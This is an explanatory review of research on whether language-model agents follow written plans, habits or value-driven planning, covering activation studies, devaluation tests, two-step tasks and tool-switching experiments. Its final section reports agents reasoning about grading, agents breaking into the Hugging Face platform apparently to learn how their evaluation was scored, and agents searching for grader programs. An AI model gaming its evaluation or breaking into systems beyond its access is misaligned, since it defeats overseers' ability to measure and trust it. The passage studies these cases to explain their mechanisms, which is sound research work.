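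Agents often write a plan near the start of a task and are supposed to follow it for many steps. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how much such a plan still affects a model's activations later. They ran Llama-3.1-70B on 80 tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household. Before the agent's second action, they prompted it to list the physical actions it would take, and it replied with a plan.

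The researchers then replayed each run in two versions. Version A kept the request and the plan, version B left both out, and the two shared the same observations, thoughts and actions. Before each action, the researchers compared the activations at the last token of the two versions:

contrast = 1 − cos(h_A, h_B)

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. The contrast is 0 when the directions match and 1 when they are at right angles. Averaged over 15 layers, the contrast fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

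A linear probe on one layer's activations explained 85 per cent of the variation in the size of the later contrast (R² = 0.85) in tasks not used to train the probe. A formula based only on the number of actions since the plan explained 58 per cent. The activations therefore contain information about the plan's remaining effect beyond what the action count provides, although the researchers chose the layer after looking at all the data.

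These results fit the idea that an agent carries its plan mainly in the text. The network has no separate memory between actions, so everything it uses must come from the conversation. The plan strongly affects the activations before the first action. The agent then writes a thought and an action that may follow from the plan, and this text can carry the plan forward in both versions.

But Mehta and Datta stress that a small contrast does not show that the model has erased the plan. The two versions also differ in length and structure, and the text they share grows with every action, which may make their activations more alike. The model might also work out a similar plan in version B without being asked, in which case the activations would match because both contained a latent plan. In Qwen3-32B, which reasons at length before it acts, the contrast instead grew to about 0.13 during the task.

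Other evidence suggests that activations hold little detail about distant steps. The route probe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* predicted GPT-OSS-20B's next move correctly 66 per cent of the time after the model had reasoned. It never predicted the next five moves correctly more than about 7 per cent of the time. Guessing would get all five right 0.1 per cent of the time, so the activations contain some information about the route, but a full plan would be hard to recover from them.

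If the written plan were all that an agent needed, keeping it while deleting the rest of the conversation should do little harm. Mehta and Datta tried this in a separate test with 150 runs for each way of managing the history:

| What the agent could still read | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Everything | 56.7% |
| Instructions and the last four messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
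| The same, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

Keeping the plan did not help, probably because a list of intended actions doesn't record which steps the agent has finished or where it found things.

### Tests that change what an outcome is worth

None of these studies made an outcome less desirable and then checked whether the agent stopped pursuing it. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) explains how researchers could adapt this test, which psychologists use on rats, for a trained agent. They would train two identical copies of an agent to earn rewards by responding to cues, one briefly and the other for much longer. They would then make one of the rewards worthless, either in a separate phase without comment or by telling the agent. They would test both copies without feedback so that neither could learn during the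 test.

If an agent keeps responding for a worthless reward, Schulz and Scheuber suggest silencing the pathway that links the cue directly to the response. If the agent then becomes sensitive to the reward's value, a habit had been overriding its knowledge of outcomes. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a language model.

Even an agent that gave up the worthless reward might not be predicting the results of its actions. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a shortcut called the successor representation, in which an agent stores how often each state leads to each later state. It calculates value as

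V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the stored expectation of reaching s′ from s, and R(s′) is the current reward there. Suppose the left door leads to cake and the right door to bread. If the cake goes bad, R changes, and the agent switches to the right door without simulating anything. But if the agent learns that someone has swapped what lies behind two inner doors, M is out of date, and it keeps choosing the wrong outer door until it has walked the new routes. Changing rewards and changing transitions therefore separates three kinds of learner:

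| Learner | Adapts at once when rewards change | Adapts at once when transitions change |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | No | No |
| Successor representation | Yes | No |
| Model-based | Yes | Yes |

People adapt better to changed rewards than to changed transitions, which suggests that they partly rely on a shortcut of this kind. A thorough test of a language-model agent would need to change both.

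Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested value more directly. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people of different nationalities. Each model's choices were consistent enough to rank the outcomes, and these rankings predicted 94 per cent of further choices.

The researchers then gave the models writing tasks, including essays and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges compared the work without seeing the promised outcome. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for a low-ranked one 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

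The models could have done better work, because when they were simply told to perform well, their work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. Their work got worse when success would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work with no outcome attached, perhaps because developers train models to resist harmful requests.

This is good evidence that the preferences a model states do not automatically work as goals. It is weaker evidence about planning, since each model wrote a single piece and had no alternative actions to compare. A model might also have ignored the promise because it was obviously fictional.

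### Two-step choices, changing tools and a useless key

Researchers have been testing language models on the two-step task for longer. In this psychology task, a participant makes two choices in a row, and how they respond to a reward after a rare transition distinguishes model-based from model-free learners.

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) concluded that GPT-3 relied on a model-based approach. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models on this task and six other experiments. By this measure, GPT-4 was significantly more model-based than people, and larger models were generally more model-based. These models are now old, and newer ones do not seem to have been given the same test.

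The choices do not show how a model makes them. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024) tests Llama on a version of the same task and reports signs of temporal-difference learning in its activations. This method corrects stored values whenever a prediction turns out wrong, and it doesn't need a world model.

An agent's training method also doesn't reliably show whether it plans. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), researchers trained a network on the two-step task with a model-free method, but its behaviour counted as model-based under psychologists' standard analysis. The network may have learned to plan, as the Sokoban agent seems to have, or it may have learned only a complicated habit that produces the same behaviour.

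*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tests whether agents abandon a routine that stops working. In the main experiment, agents handled scheduling requests with three groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group was reliable at a time, and the reliable group could change without warning several times over 90 turns.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stuck to one combination of tools in only 9 per cent of the periods Ye examined, far less often than the other three models. But it coped mainly by calling reliable and unreliable tools together. When Ye then told the agents to reuse whichever tool had last worked and to switch after a failure, GPT-5.5's score for consistently choosing the reliable group rose from 0.14 to 0.86, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rose only from 0.25 to 0.32.

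Persisting with a broken tool looks like habit, but switching to another tool would not prove that an agent plans, because the agents could see which calls failed and a model-free learner would also switch after enough failures. Schulz and Scheuber's proposed test withholds feedback for this reason.

Agents also have to decide when to give up a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) uses a task in which people tend to keep pursuing a goal long after a better one is available. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed fewer goals than people did and was worse at choosing the best alternative after switching goals. Its choices therefore followed the value of the available goals imperfectly.

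Measures of goal-directedness are meant to separate an agent's effort from its ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* summarises one such measure, developed by Everitt and colleagues, which compares what an agent does with what it is capable of. An agent that fails because it can't do part of a task may still be fully goal-directed, while one that could succeed but doesn't use its abilities is less so. Everitt and colleagues found that goal-directedness in language models is measurably different from performance.

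The grid-world researchers tested whether things unrelated to the goal influenced the agent's behaviour. Rotating or mirroring the grid did not significantly change GPT-OSS-20B's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its inefficient moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys lead to progress in games. If so, the agent was partly following that association while pursuing its assigned goal.

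### Why apparent motives do not reveal the mechanism

Agents outside these small worlds can appear to have clear motives. Anthropic found unspoken reasoning about grading in training transcripts of its model Claude Mythos Preview. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the Hugging Face platform. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation was scored.

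Findings like these matter for safety whatever produces the behaviour, but several mechanisms could explain them. Suppose an agent searches a computer for the program that will grade its work. The agent may value a high score and predict that reading the program will help it get one. Or training may have rewarded searching for graders so often that it became a habit. Or the agent may be imitating people who look for the marking scheme before an exam. The agent would open the same files in all three cases.

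An agent may write down a motive that did not produce its decision. Its activations can reveal a concern that the written text leaves out, but the methods that translate activations into English, such as natural language autoencoders, sometimes invent details. Even an accurate translation shows only that the model represented the grader, not that it acted on that representation. Luo and colleagues' results show that a model's choices can depart far from what its activations contain.

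Schulz and Scheuber suggest testing whether other models can predict a model's answers from the same prompt before crediting it with a mental state. They tried this on an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about traumatic events. Three models from other developers predicted both the rise in its anxiety score and the fall after a relaxation text. GPT-4 could therefore have been continuing the text in a familiar way, without any state resembling anxiety. The same test would help with stated motives. If other models can predict that an agent will write about its grader, the writing is weak evidence of a motive.

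A more informative test would change whether knowing the grading rules is useful. Researchers could put an agent in a task where its score is already final, a situation it wasn't trained in, and see whether it still looks for the grader. If it does, habit or imitation becomes a more likely explanation. If it stops, the expected benefit probably mattered, although researchers would have to vary the wording to check that the agent wasn't responding to a cue in the prompt.

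What developers should do about an agent that opens grading files depends partly on why it opens them. If it does so only out of habit, hiding the files may be enough to stop it, but an agent that plans towards a higher score would look for another way to get one.
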